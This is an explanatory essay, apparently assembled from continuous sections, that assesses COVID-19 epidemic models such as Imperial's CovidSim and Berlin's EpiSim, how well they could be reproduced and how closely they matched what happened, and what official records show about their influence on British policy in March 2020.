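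Complaints about the code's style were largely justified, but they concerned the risk of errors and did not identify any. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge listed the criticisms in Communications of the ACM, including missing comments, a monolithic structure, and assumptions hidden in the code that readers would have to reverse-engineer. Hidden assumptions are the most serious of these faults in a model used to advise governments, because they are hard for other scientists to find and challenge.

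A computer draws its "random" numbers from a fixed sequence, which starts from a number called the seed. Runs of an agent-based model with different seeds should differ from one another, but two runs with the same seed and the same inputs should match exactly. Critics who objected to randomness often confused the expected variation between seeds with a failure to reproduce a run from the same seed. When identical runs don't match, programmers have trouble telling whether a change in the output comes from a change in the model or from a bug. CovidSim had this problem in at least one case. It could save its simulated network of people and places to a file and load it again, and researchers in Edinburgh found that a run using the saved file differed considerably from the run that had created it. A developer supplied a fix.

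Sunetra Gupta, an epidemiologist at Oxford, made a different objection in the same newspaper. She argued that the data up to the lockdown fitted two extreme cases. In one, about 1% of infected people died and fewer than 10% of the population had been infected. In the other, as few as 0.01% died and more than half the population had been infected. She was right that early death counts alone could not separate the two, but later deaths could. At a death rate of 0.01%, the virus would kill about 6,500 people in Great Britain even if it infected everyone, but Rice and colleagues had to set their simulations to about 15,600 deaths by 9 April to match the records.

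Imperial replied that the government had never relied on a single model, and that the case for lockdown rested on the virus being highly transmissible and killing more than 0.5% of the people it infected. Wooldridge reports that Ferguson's own defence was lack of time. More careful software engineering would have delayed the report, and he later estimated that locking down a week earlier might have saved 20,000 lives. That is a good reason for not rewriting the program in March 2020, but it does not explain why a model intended for pandemics had not been rewritten for more than a decade before then, or why the original program stayed private afterwards.

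### Running the program again

Rerunning the code tests whether the program produced the published numbers, but not whether it works as intended, because a program with an error can give the same wrong answer every time.

Stephen Eglen of Cambridge ran that first test on Report 9. He had co-founded Codecheck, a project whose reviewers rerun the code behind scientific papers. CODECHECK (2020) published his certificate on 29 May, twelve days after the *Sunday Telegraph* had described the results as impossible to replicate. According to Cambridge's Department of Applied Mathematics and Theoretical Physics, he and Kacper Kornet reran all the simulations on the faculty's high-performance computer. Imperial provided the program and the scripts that summarise its output. Eglen's results were identical to those Ferguson had generated with the released version, and mostly within 5% of the numbers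 printed in Report 9.

Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* gives three reasons for the small differences: programmers had made the code deterministic, the population files had changed slightly, and each new figure was an average of ten runs, whereas Report 9 used one run per scenario. Relying on single runs was a weakness of Report 9. Rice and colleagues found that total deaths and demand for beds varied by around 5% from run to run. Chance could therefore explain the gap between 60,000 and 57,000 beds in the table, but not the gap between 510,000 and 258,000 deaths.

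Eglen did not review the epidemiology, and he tested the cleaned-up program. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, a team from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland, also obtained the original. In *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code* (2021), they reproduced the numbers in Report 9 exactly, but only on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, and not on a Linux computer. The published figures therefore did come from Imperial's program, and the critics were right that the original was sensitive to the machine it ran on. The released version gives the same output on Linux, Mac and Windows if the user fixes the seeds and the number of threads, the parts of the program's work that run in parallel.

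CODECHECK certified the LSHTM model on 9 April, seven weeks before it certified CovidSim. *CovidSim Report 9* (Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, 2020), released on 1 June, contains the files that allow anyone to regenerate the main British tables.

The evidence that the code was correct is more indirect. Carmack said it did better in his analysis tools than much newer code, and that the bugs he found were mostly in parts of the program that the simulations did not use. He had read the code closely, but he was not an outside judge because he had worked on it for Imperial. The agreement of CovidSim's results with simple arithmetic and with the LSHTM model is better evidence for the overall scale of the epidemic, because a bug in CovidSim could not have affected either. Neither check covers the finer comparisons between packages of measures, which only the full simulation can produce.

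Rice and colleagues found one mistake in those comparisons. The closure policy should have covered three quarters of universities, but the input file for the package with 363,000 deaths left all universities open. Eglen's rerun could not have revealed this because it used the same input file.

### What the Edinburgh team found

Rice and colleagues, physicists at the University of Edinburgh, reran CovidSim to see what the government could have learned from it in March 2020. They used the released code and Imperial's input files, simulated 800 days, and averaged ten runs for each scenario. Their results closely matched Report 9. They describe the model as "independently validated and verified", but that goes too far. Although the researchers were independent, they did not write their own code, and one of them had supervised the testing of CovidSim before its release.

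Rice and colleagues then compared the simulation with deaths in the spring. With the values of R in Report 9, the simulated epidemic grew too slowly. The best fit had an R between 3.0 and 3.5 and an earlier start to the epidemic. With 6.5 days between one infection and the next, infections double about every five days at an R of 2.4 and about every three and a half days at an R of 3.5. Rice and colleagues note that cases in Britain may have been doubling every three days in early March. Imported infections could account for part of that speed, as they did in Berlin.

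With the higher R, contacts had to fall by 71% instead of 58% to stop the growth, and the government had less time to act. The error in Report 9 therefore made the case for strict measures look weaker than it was.

Rice and colleagues write that CovidSim would have produced a good forecast if its users had started from an R of about 3.5. They chose that value after seeing the deaths, so the good fit is calibration and does not show that anyone could have predicted the wave with CovidSim. They acknowledge that changing other inputs could also have made the model fit the data.

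### Why closing schools could raise the number of deaths

In Report 9, adding closures to isolation, quarantine and distancing by over-70s raises total deaths from 258,000 to 363,000, a result the report's text hardly discusses. Rice and colleagues reproduced this and traced it to the timing of infections in different age groups.

Without school closures, the simulation produces one large wave while the measures are in force. Most of the people infected are young, because older people are keeping their distance, and few of the young die. When the over-70s return to normal life after four months, many of the people around them are immune and few are still infectious.

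With schools closed, the first wave is much smaller. When they reopen, a second wave spreads among younger people, who have had little chance to become immune. The over-70s then end their distancing while many people are still infectious, and a third wave reaches them. In Report 9, the death rate among infected people is 9.3% for those over 80, about 310 times the 0.03% for those in their twenties.

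Distancing by everyone has the same effect. Adding it to isolation and quarantine for three months raises deaths from 349,000 to 443,000.

Another possible explanation is that children at home infect their parents and grandparents instead of their classmates. Rice and colleagues tested it by raising the infection rate at home to an extremely high level, but doing so had little effect compared with the closures.

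The finding that closing schools can increase deaths applies to a temporary closure that ends before the population is immune or vaccinated, not to school closures in general. In the suppression runs, where closures return whenever cases rise, adding them to the other three measures cuts deaths from 87,000 to 13,000. Closing schools alone for three months also lowers deaths slightly, from 510,000 to 501,000. The extra deaths appear when a closure is effective enough to delay infections until after older people stop protecting themselves.

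Rice and colleagues excluded vaccines, as Report 9 had done, and stated that their conclusion depended on this. Vaccination began within nine months of the first lockdown. An infection postponed until after a person is vaccinated may never happen or may be mild, so postponing infections had more benefit than the simulation could show.

The size of the effect also depends on how easily children pass on the virus. Ferguson and colleagues assumed that children transmit as much as adults. In June, Ferguson told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the data on this were still unclear, and that modelling groups reached different conclusions about schools depending on what they assumed. If children transmit less, school closures do less to suppress the first wave and are less likely to cause a later one.

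*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics*, a later study, fitted a model to data from 74 countries for 2020 to 2022 and then simulated the same epidemics with schools open throughout. Its median estimate is that closures raised COVID-19 deaths in the United Kingdom by 7%, the least favourable result for any of the countries. It also estimates that closures reduced deaths by 73% in Thailand and lowered the peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the 74 countries. The British estimate gives some support to the Edinburgh explanation, since it came from a different model and real closure dates. But it is still a simulated comparison, and 7% is far smaller than the 41% increase in the Report 9 scenario.

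As with the order of vaccination, the best policy depends on the aim. Rice and colleagues point out that minimising deaths, protecting intensive-care units and minimising infections each require a different policy. In the disputed scenario, closing schools lowers the peak demand for beds but raises deaths. At a trigger of 3,000 intensive-care cases, peak demand falls from 60,000 beds to 35,000, while deaths rise from 258,000 to 347,000.

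### The missing care homes

Like EpiSim, the model behind Report 9 had no care homes. A person over 70 in a flat can keep their distance, as Report 9 assumes, but care home residents, many of them frail, live together and depend on carers who come and go every day. An infection that enters the building can reach dozens of residents at once.

This gap affects the best mitigation strategy more than any other, because its advantage comes from protecting the over-70s. If many of them can't be protected, the estimate of 258,000 deaths is too low. The Edinburgh team's preference for shielding the most vulnerable over closing schools also depends on shielding being possible. Rice and colleagues themselves say that modellers lacked important information at the outset, including how difficult it would be to shield care home residents.

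Care homes also complicate the comparison with real deaths. The Edinburgh team's best fit implied that about 10% of the population had caught the virus in the first wave, whereas antibody tests in June 2020 suggested about 5%. The tests may have missed some infections. Or the gap may arise because many deaths happened in care homes, so it took fewer infections to cause the same number of deaths than it would in a model where the virus spreads through ordinary households. The model could then match the death curve while overestimating infections.

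### How uncertain inputs affect the results

A single run with one set of inputs, as in Report 9, does not show how much the results would change if the inputs were slightly different. Ferguson and colleagues had varied R, the triggers and the death rate, and found that the ranking of mitigation policies stayed the same, but they did not vary most of the other inputs. Edeling and colleagues set out to vary the inputs systematically.

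The researchers counted 940 inputs in CovidSim, many of which, such as the vaccine settings, had no role in these simulations. With advice from the Imperial team, they selected 60 inputs to vary. They gave each a range based on data or expert judgement and treated every value in that range as equally likely. Trying every combination was impossible, since even two values per input would require about a billion billion runs.

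Their method instead decides step by step which inputs deserve more computing time:

1. It runs CovidSim with the inputs at their central values.
2. It changes inputs and builds a simple formula that approximates the program's output.
3. It runs CovidSim at new points and measures how far the formula is off.
4. It adds more values for the inputs where the formula errs most, and repeats the process.

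The method keeps inputs that hardly affect the output at their central values. After three exploratory rounds, 19 inputs had received extra runs at least once, and the team varied these together in the final study. The team ran CovidSim 3,000 times for each of two scenarios on a supercomputer in Poland. The only influential inputs the method can miss are among the 880 left out at the start, so the result depends partly on the judgement of the model's own developers.

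Both scenarios used all four suppression measures. The first had an R of 2.4 and switched distancing and closures on at 60 new intensive-care cases a week and off at 15. The second had an R of 2.6, with triggers of 400 and 300. Three inputs accounted for about half of the variation in deaths in the first scenario and about two thirds in the second:

- the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious
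- the delay before people with symptoms isolate
- how far social distancing reduces contacts in the community

The latent period mattered mainly at the beginning. Overall, inputs that describe interventions and behaviour had the most influence. Details of geography had little, although much of CovidSim's complexity lies in where people live, work and go to school. The projected death toll depended mostly on a few behavioural inputs that nobody could have measured in March 2020.

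Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths for the first scenario. The average over the 3,000 runs was almost twice that, with a small chance of roughly 45,000 to 50,000 deaths. The original figure lay near the lower end of the range containing the middle 68% of outcomes, so roughly five in six combinations of inputs produced more deaths. Even the highest of these totals are far below the 258,000 deaths projected under the best mitigation strategy. The team did not run the same test on mitigation, so the comparison is incomplete, but suppression would have to perform much worse than in almost all of these runs to lose its advantage over mitigation.

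To measure how much the model magnifies uncertainty, Edeling and colleagues divided the standard deviation of each quantity by its mean, which gives its relative spread. The inputs had an average relative spread of 0.195. The relative spread of the simulated deaths was 0.610 in the first scenario and 0.387 in the second, so the model magnified uncertainty by factors of 3.13 and 1.99. The abstract gives the larger factor as "up to 300%".

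These factors do not show that the code was faulty, because the uncertainties in several inputs always add up. If deaths were proportional to three independent inputs with this much uncertainty, the factor would be about 1.8, and with 19 such inputs it would be about 5. Epidemics also grow exponentially, so a small change in the rate of spread produces a large change in deaths. A well-written program based on the same equations would magnify the uncertainty by the same amount. The factors do show that a single figure for deaths deserved little confidence.

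The test also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because Edeling and colleagues kept R and the triggers fixed within each scenario and could not change the structure of the model. The range of simulated outcomes did not capture Britain's actual deaths. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios, and the first scenario clearly gave too few deaths. Estimating the triggers from real data did not solve the problem. The team agreed with Rice and colleagues that the epidemic must have started earlier than Report 9 had assumed.

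The two studies are compatible, because the Edinburgh team obtained its good fit by changing R and the start date, which Edeling and colleagues had held fixed. Varying other uncertain inputs over a wide range cannot make up for wrong values of those two. Edeling and colleagues also point out that Ferguson's group never claimed to match the death counts of the following months, and that its main message was the need to combine several measures.

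They still argue that governments should see the whole range. In the second scenario, the single run with Report 9's inputs reaches 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. With the same measures but other plausible inputs, the model reaches that number in less than 200 days, which would give a health ministry about a third as long to prepare.

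## How the models compared with what happened

The Edinburgh team matched CovidSim to Britain's deaths only by changing its inputs after the event. It is harder to judge whether a model was right at the time, because people hear its warnings and act on them. Suppose a round of infections brings 100 patients to hospital and R is 1.5. A model would then project about 500 patients four rounds later. If people respond by going out 20% less, and infections fall with the square of activity, as they do outside the home in EpiSim, R drops to 0.96 and the fourth round brings about 85 patients. The warning now looks six times too high, although the calculation was correct. A model that had overestimated R from the start would look just as wrong, and patient numbers alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

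Researchers can still learn from events by rerunning a model with people's real behaviour, looking for a place that came close to a scenario's conditions, or comparing simulated effects with estimates from other data.

### EpiSim and the second wave in Berlin

Müller and colleagues tested the forecasts EpiSim would have made on five dates in 2020, from 1 May to 1 September. For each date, a search program chose Θ, the parameter that converts exposure into infections, using only the hospital numbers up to that day. The team then ran the simulation forward and scored it against the number of COVID-19 patients in Berlin's hospitals in September and October, when the second wave was building.

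One version of the simulation kept people's activity at its level on the last day of calibration. The other used actual activity levels from phone data for the whole period. Both assumed four imported infections a day and the average temperatures of the previous ten years.

The score compares logarithms, so a prediction that is 50% too high counts about the same whether the hospitals hold 40 patients or 400. With natural logarithms, the usual choice, an error of 0.1 means the simulation's predictions were typically off by about 10%, and an error of 0.7 means they were typically off by a factor of two.

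| Calibrated up to | Frozen activity level | Error in the calibration period | Prediction error, frozen activity | Prediction error, real activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 71% | 0.372 | 5.500 | 0.34 |
| 1 June | 88% | 0.252 | 0.187 | 0.74 |
| 1 July | 90% | 0.232 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| 1 August | 90% | 0.200 | 0.033 | 0.37 |
| 1 September | 96% | 0.181 | 0.442 | 0.52 |

Müller and colleagues conclude that the correct activity level is crucial, especially for longer-term predictions, and that their model predicts the autumn wave very well even when calibrated only to the end of April. The May run supports these conclusions. Berliners were at 71% of their normal activity on that date and later mostly between 80% and 100%. By the square rule, infections outside the home are about half their normal level at 71% activity and about 80% at 90% activity. The model with activity frozen at 71%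 therefore had far too little transmission, and using the real activity data cut its error from 5.5 to 0.34.

The other four runs contradict this reading. In all four, the error was larger with the real activity data, on average about two and a half times as large (0.44 against 0.18). If the model had the link between activity and infections right, replacing the assumed activity with real data should have reduced the error. Two errors may have cancelled out. Activity was back to normal in September, above the 88% to 90% that the June, July and August runs assumed. If the model also let infections grow too easily, assuming too little activity would have hidden that.

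More data did not reliably improve the predictions either. Each later run fit the past better, but the September run, which had the most data and the shortest period to predict, predicted less accurately than the July and August runs in both versions.

The test also relied on autumn data. The search program did not use them, but the team had already used them to set the autumn temperature threshold and to halve the hospitalisation rates. The May run therefore shows that one value of Θ can work for both spring and autumn, but not that the team could have predicted the autumn wave in May.

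An adviser in May would not have had phone data for October, so the frozen version is closer to what a ministry could have received at the time. On 1 May it failed badly. The version with real activity tests whether the model gets infections right once behaviour is known, which is the fair way to judge a scenario, and its results were mixed.

A better test would use predictions that the group made before the event. Müller and colleagues published one in a paper dated 24 November 2020. Germany had restricted leisure activities from 2 November, and they expected this to stop exponential growth but not to bring infections down quickly, so the country would need further measures. The prediction was right, since Germany closed most of its schools in December, but it was a modest success because the restrictions had already been in force for three weeks. The group left other predictions out of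 the paper because they would soon be out of date, but its reports to the research ministry are public and dated, so anyone could check the predictions in the whole series.

### A test across a change of policy

The November restrictions also tested the Bonn model of Gabler and colleagues. The researchers took the number of contacts per person from diaries that more than 2,000 people in Germany and three neighbouring countries had kept before the pandemic. They fitted four infection probabilities, for schools, work, households and leisure, to German case numbers from August 2020 onwards. The fitted period included nothing like the November restrictions, so the model could not predict their effect by continuing a trend.

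Gabler and colleagues simulated an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic scenario. Up to 24 November, actual case numbers were between those in the neutral and pessimistic scenarios. The researchers write that the model "convincingly passes" this test.

Predicting the effect of a new policy is the right kind of test, and the model did reasonably well. But three weeks is only a few rounds of infection, and reported cases lag infections, so the early part of the period mostly reflects infections from before the restrictions. The team had no reliable data on how far people cut their leisure contacts, and with three scenarios based on different assumptions, the real curve could easily fall somewhere between them. The first version of the paper appeared in December, after the data had come in.

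The same simulation projected explosive growth in all three scenarios if Germany ended the restrictions on 30 November, as originally planned. Germany kept them, so this projection cannot be checked against what happened.

### Sweden

Sweden is the most useful case for checking a scenario of weak restrictions, because its government chose milder measures than its neighbours and kept to them through the first wave. In *Intervention strategies against COVID-19 and their estimated impact on Swedish healthcare capacity* (April 2020), Gardner, Willem and colleagues adapted Imperial's approach to simulate all 10.09 million residents of Sweden from 10 April to 29 June. They compared the government's strategy with four stricter ones. Under the government's strategy, they projected that patients would need more than 40 times the country's pre-pandemic intensive-care capacity in May, and their median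 estimate was 96,000 deaths (range 52,000 to 183,000).

The paper gives the figure of 96,000 for two different scenarios. In its main findings the figure is for the strategy then in force, but in a summary it is for no mitigation, and the policies then in place would lower it by about 15%, to roughly 82,000.

Sweden had reported 5,741 deaths by the end of July, according to *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (Quinn, Connolly and colleagues, 2025). The model's median was 14 to 17 times that number, and even the lower end of its range was nine times as high.

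The projection was extreme even if nobody who needed intensive care got a bed. With the inputs of Report 9, about 1.6% of infected people would die in that case. Roughly five to six million Swedes, more than half the population, would have had to catch the virus by the end of June for 82,000 to 96,000 to die.

The government did roughly what the scenario assumed, so the projection's error can't be excused on the grounds that it was only a scenario. Gardner and colleagues also can't explain the whole gap by saying that Swedes were more careful than the model assumed. Even the strictest of their five strategies, which Sweden never imposed, cut deaths only to about a third, or some 32,000, which is still more than five times the real number. Either the model's inputs for the virus and the state of the epidemic in April were wrong, or people reduced risky contacts more than the model allowed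 under any policy.

Quinn and colleagues cite another estimate from Imperial's model, 34,895 first-wave deaths in Sweden if the whole population practised social distancing. They consider this scenario the closest match to what Sweden did, but the estimate is six times the actual number. A different simulation, fitted to data from the Stockholm region, reproduced Swedish deaths up to the end of May by assuming moderate to strong distancing. Its scenarios ranged from 5,000 to 41,000 deaths by 1 September. A model could therefore reproduce Sweden's deaths, but only if its builders knew how people were behaving, which nobody knew well in early April.

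### Staying at home before the order

Phone data from Berlin show such behaviour more directly. The government cancelled large events on 7 March 2020, and over the following week people spent less time outside their homes, before the authorities closed schools, clubs and bars. Activity dropped considerably further between 14 and 21 March, before the government banned most contact between households and closed restaurants and non-essential shops. In spring, people also began gradually returning to their usual routines before the government relaxed the contact ban. Müller and colleagues concluded that society had come to a halt by itself and that the government probably stabilised or reinforced what was happening anyway.

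That goes somewhat too far. The drop in the second week came before the contact ban but after the school closures, which forced many parents to stay at home. Even the first drop followed the cancellation of events, which the team says raised awareness. The data show that people did much more than the law required at the time, but not how they would have behaved if the government had done and said nothing.

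Voluntary reductions in contact affect every comparison between a policy and its absence. If people would have cut their contacts by a third without an order, only the reduction beyond that is due to the order. Gabler and colleagues warn that a model without voluntary reductions overestimates the effect of policies and so biases the advice. Their own model included only one such reaction at the time, in which people with symptoms cut most of their contacts by 70%.

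### Simulated effects and statistical estimates

Statisticians estimated the effects of the same measures without simulating individuals. They collected the dates on which many governments introduced each measure and looked at how R changed afterwards. *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19* (Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues, 2020) covered 41 countries from January to May 2020. *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19* (Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021), by several of the same researchers, covered 114 regions of seven European countries during the second wave.

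To compare EpiSim with such studies, Müller and colleagues divided each activity's contribution to R by the total of 2.24. Two of their percentages do not match their figures. They gave 21% for schools and universities, which together contribute 0.38, or 17% of the total. They gave 92% for leisure, which contributes 1.04, or 46%. Cutting R by 92% would leave 0.18, but infections at home alone contribute 0.44.

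The table uses the corrected values. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| What governments close or ban | EpiSim | Brauner and colleagues, first wave | Sharma and colleagues, second wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools and universities | 17% | 38% (16 to 54) | 7% (4 to 10) |
| Leisure or gatherings | 46% (all winter leisure) | 42% (17 to 60) (gatherings of more than 10) | 26% (18 to 32) (all gatherings) |
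| Shops | 4% (with errands) | – | 12% (7 to 18) (with services such as hairdressers) |
| Most or all non-essential businesses | – | 27% (−3 to 49) | 35% (29 to 41) |

EpiSim's figure for education lies between the two statistical estimates. A third study, *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections*, estimates a 17% reduction from school closures in the first wave, but the interval runs from −2% to 36% and the reduction is in new infections rather than R.

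Müller and colleagues give the halt in arrivals of infected travellers in March 2020 as another reason for the much higher first-wave estimate of Brauner and colleagues, besides parents staying at home and people becoming more cautious. A statistical model without data on these changes may attribute all their effects to school closures. Brauner and colleagues partly accept this, writing that their method cannot separate the infections that closures prevented in classrooms from those they prevented by signalling how serious the situation was and so making people more cautious. The timing of measures made the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues report that in the first wave, 83% of a region's other measures typically started within the same ten days as any given one, compared with 23% in the second wave.

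The explanation is plausible, but it could account for almost any gap between EpiSim and a larger estimate. The second wave is a partial check, because by then closing schools was no longer an early alarm signal. If the explanation is right, the estimate should have fallen towards EpiSim's 17%, but it fell to 7%. Sharma and colleagues attribute the low figure mainly to precautions such as ventilation, testing and smaller groups, whereas EpiSim's 17% is for schools and universities without precautions. The two results are compatible, but the comparison cannot confirm EpiSim's number.

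The estimates for leisure agree more closely. Sharma and colleagues estimate that closing restaurants, pubs and cafés lowers R by 12%, nightclubs by 12% and entertainment venues by 3%, and that banning all gatherings lowers it by 26%. If these effects multiply, together they lower R by about 44%, very close to EpiSim's 46%. This supports the Berlin group's advice that leisure mattered most, but not the exact size of the effect. EpiSim's figure would be about 32% if a quarter of leisure buildings had poor ventilation instead of the assumed half, and that also lies within the first-wave interval for gatherings.

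EpiSim probably underestimates transmission in shops. It gives them a very low risk because each customer has ten square metres of space. Its estimate of 4% is below the entire interval given by Sharma and colleagues, who stress that contacts in shops are brief but very numerous.

The statistical estimates are uncertain too. Haug, Geyrhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking the effectiveness of worldwide COVID-19 government interventions*, analysed 6,068 measures with four different methods. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins, in a note with the same title, point out that all four methods rely on similar assumptions and are open to bias. Müller and colleagues list Haug's estimates for closing schools and universities as 16% and 21%, depending on the method. These figures appear to be reductions in R itself, of 0.16 and 0.21. If so, EpiSim's 0.38 is about twice as high as these estimates rather than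 nearly the same.

*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* calls the evidence on lockdowns contested and cites Bendavid and colleagues, who found that more restrictive measures had no significant additional effect over less restrictive ones. The effects of measures also change with circumstances. Sharma and colleagues found that their second-wave estimates predicted transmission in the third wave better than first-wave estimates did.

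### The assumed effect of masks

In EpiSim, masks cut exposure by 70% or more if both people wear one. The values behind this reduction have weaker support than the model's ranking of activities. Müller and colleagues took them from another modelling paper, and a review they cite found a much smaller effect for masks of unspecified type than for N95 masks.

Randomised trials provide stricter evidence because chance decides who receives masks, so careful people aren't concentrated in one group. The Cochrane review of physical measures against respiratory viruses pools such trials. The *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis* reports that the Cochrane review rated the certainty of the evidence for most of these measures as low or very low. The trials therefore give little support to reductions as large as those in EpiSim.

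The trials do not refute EpiSim's filtering values either, because they compare people who were asked to wear masks with people who were not. Many participants wear the mask only part of the time, and they can still catch the virus at home. Even by EpiSim's own figures, the measured effect could be small. Shops and public transport contribute 0.21 of the model's total R of 2.26, or about 9% of infections. A surgical mask cuts the wearer's intake to 30%, so wearing one in those places would prevent about 6.5% of that person's infections. If 2% of the comparison group caught the virus, a trial would need more than 150,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A trial with a few thousand participants would probably miss the effect even if EpiSim's filtering values were right.

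But a government deciding on a mask rule needs to know what happens when it tells people to wear masks, and the trials measure something closer to that than the filtering values do. Sharma and colleagues estimate that requiring masks in most shared spaces, rather than only some, lowered R by 12%, with an interval of 7% to 17%. In EpiSim, if 90% of people already wear cloth masks in shops and on public transport, extending mask-wearing to workplaces, schools, day care and universities lowers R by about 18%. The simulated effect is about 50% larger than the estimate, as one would expect if fewer than 90% of people complied.

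### Did forecasting fail?

John Ioannidis, an epidemiologist at Stanford, and two colleagues argued as early as 2020 that forecasting for COVID-19 had failed. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions and selective reporting, among other things. In an opinion article, Quinn and colleagues also criticise governments. All of them had criticised some part of the pandemic response at the time. They accept that models can be useful, especially early in an epidemic, but argue that governments relied on them too heavily and gave alarming results more weight than moderate ones.

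Critics' main complaint is that nobody could prove the models wrong once governments had acted on the warnings. Researchers then measured the success of the restrictions by comparing what happened with the same kind of simulated epidemics. The objection is serious for any study whose only evidence for a policy is the gap between real and simulated deaths, because a model that overestimates the epidemic also overestimates the benefit of the policy.

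The agent-based models in Britain and Germany did simulate what would happen with the policies in place, although Quinn and colleagues also write that modellers typically did not. Report 9 compared a series of policies, and EpiSim used measured behaviour. The complaint that nobody checked the models regularly is fairer. The Berlin group sent its first report to the research ministry on 8 April 2020, but the journal article with its out-of-sample test did not appear until October 2021.

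Report 9 is also rightly criticized for leaving out any seasonal effect. According to Quinn and colleagues, this omission goes back to an influenza model for Thailand, whose builders left seasons out because their effect in the tropics was unclear. The Berlin team's model, EpiSim, reproduced the second wave only after the team made infections depend on the weather, which supports the criticism.

Modellers usually reply that their results were scenarios, not forecasts. This is a good defence of Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, because people in Britain did change theirs. It doesn't help where a government came close to the scenario's conditions, as in Sweden. It also fails if the assumption was never realistic. A minister deciding whether to order people to stay at home needs to know what people will do without the order. A scenario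 in which they carry on as normal makes the order look more effective than it is, even if every calculation is correct.

Quinn and colleagues also cite the British government's decision in December 2021 against a lockdown that model-based advice had favoured. They write that the predicted deaths exceeded the actual number by a factor of 20. Actual conditions were again close to those of a scenario without a lockdown, so the comparison is legitimate in principle. But modellers usually publish several scenarios with different assumptions about the severity of the virus and people's caution, and Quinn and colleagues do not say which one they used. An error of that size would be as damaging as the Swedish one if it came from the scenario that best matched the real conditions, but it would be only weak evidence against the model if the scenario was deliberately pessimistic.

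## What the official records show about influence

Dated reports and minutes often show whether decision-makers had a model's result in time, and sometimes whether they used it. They rarely show whether the decision would have been different without it, because ministers and modellers were watching the same case numbers and could have reached the same conclusion separately. A model changed a decision only if all three conditions hold. Official papers therefore allow a stricter test of the common press view that epidemic models drove government policy. Johnston (2026), for example, writes in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, an article for GB News, that projections from Imperial College and other groups shaped decisions in Britain and abroad.

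### Britain in March 2020

The fullest record comes from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a public inquiry led by the former judge Heather Hallett, which published its findings on political decision-making in November 2025. In total, 166 people testified, according to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025). More than 7,000 documents from the period are now public, including emails, diaries and WhatsApp messages, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*.

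Scientific advice reached ministers mainly through SAGE, which combined the work of modellers with that of doctors, virologists and behavioural scientists. Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, chaired the group. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, explains that SAGE gave a consensus view and did not make policy. An Imperial result therefore normally passed through SPI-M-O and SAGE and became part of a joint position before a minister heard of it.

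Ferguson thought this process was too slow. He wrote in a further witness statement, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) released, that his group had published its first estimate of the death rate among infected people on 11 February. SPI-M-O did not report such estimates in its consensus statement until after 1 March, because it wanted comparable figures from several independent groups.

Planning for restrictions began well before Report 9. Graham Medley, a modeller at LSHTM and member of SAGE, testified that it was clear as early as February that the health service would be overwhelmed (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). Hallett states in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance* that all four governments of the United Kingdom knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of people caught the virus, so Report 9's figure of 81%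 for an epidemic without restrictions did not surprise them. The Chief Medical Officer's office noted in its closing submission (OCMO, 2024) that SAGE had advised the government on 5 March to plan for "behavioural and social interventions".

Ferguson also approached Downing Street directly. On 10 March he emailed an Imperial paper on when to introduce restrictions to Ben Warner, an adviser in the Prime Minister's office. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 22 November 2023* (2023), he was extremely keen for the Prime Minister to see and understand it. The email shows that Imperial's work reached Downing Street six days before Report 9 came out, but not that Boris Johnson read the paper or changed his mind because of it.

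On 12 March the government moved from trying to contain the virus to delaying it, and asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated, and that slowing the spread would not be enough to protect hospitals. The undercount was a strong reason to act sooner, regardless of what any simulation projected. For example, if the true number was four times higher and infections were doubling every four days, the epidemic was eight days further ahead than planners had believed.

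SAGE's minutes from the middle of the month are the clearest record of the role modelling had in its advice. According to extracts that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) prepared for its hearings, SAGE agreed to base its advice on what the health service needed and what modelling of the measures suggested, rather than on the limited evidence about whether enough people would comply for long enough. The advice still depended on assumptions about compliance, because the models, including the one behind Report 9, needed them.

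The same minutes record that SAGE still considered school closures one of the less effective single measures, but thought they might become necessary to keep demand for critical care within the health service's capacity. SAGE also feared that closures would spread infections at smaller gatherings and among vulnerable people, and would keep health workers at home, so it asked for more modelling. On 18 March it backed national closures, and the government announced them the same day. This is the closest the British record comes to linking a request for modelling directly to a decision. But the minutes refer to modelling in general, and several groups were supplying it.

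Report 9 appeared on 16 March. On the same day the government advised people to isolate if they were ill, quarantine with their households and keep their distance from others. These measures match three of the four in Imperial's strictest package. If the results influenced the announcement, they must have reached ministers before publication, through SAGE or through contacts such as the one with Warner. The government closed pubs and restaurants on 20 March and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, a lockdown that Report 9 had not simulated.

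The lockdown of 23 March may owe more to new data than to Report 9. The blog julesandjames (2023) argues from SAGE's minutes that the scientists did not correct their estimate of the doubling time of infections to three days until 23 March. Ferguson's retrospective estimate for mid-March is 3.7 to 4.2 days, which he places within the range that Report 9 had explored. The Edinburgh reruns are evidence against this, since Rice and colleagues needed an R above that range to match the deaths. If SAGE did revise the doubling time that late, it did so on the day of the lockdown, when Report 9 was already a week old.

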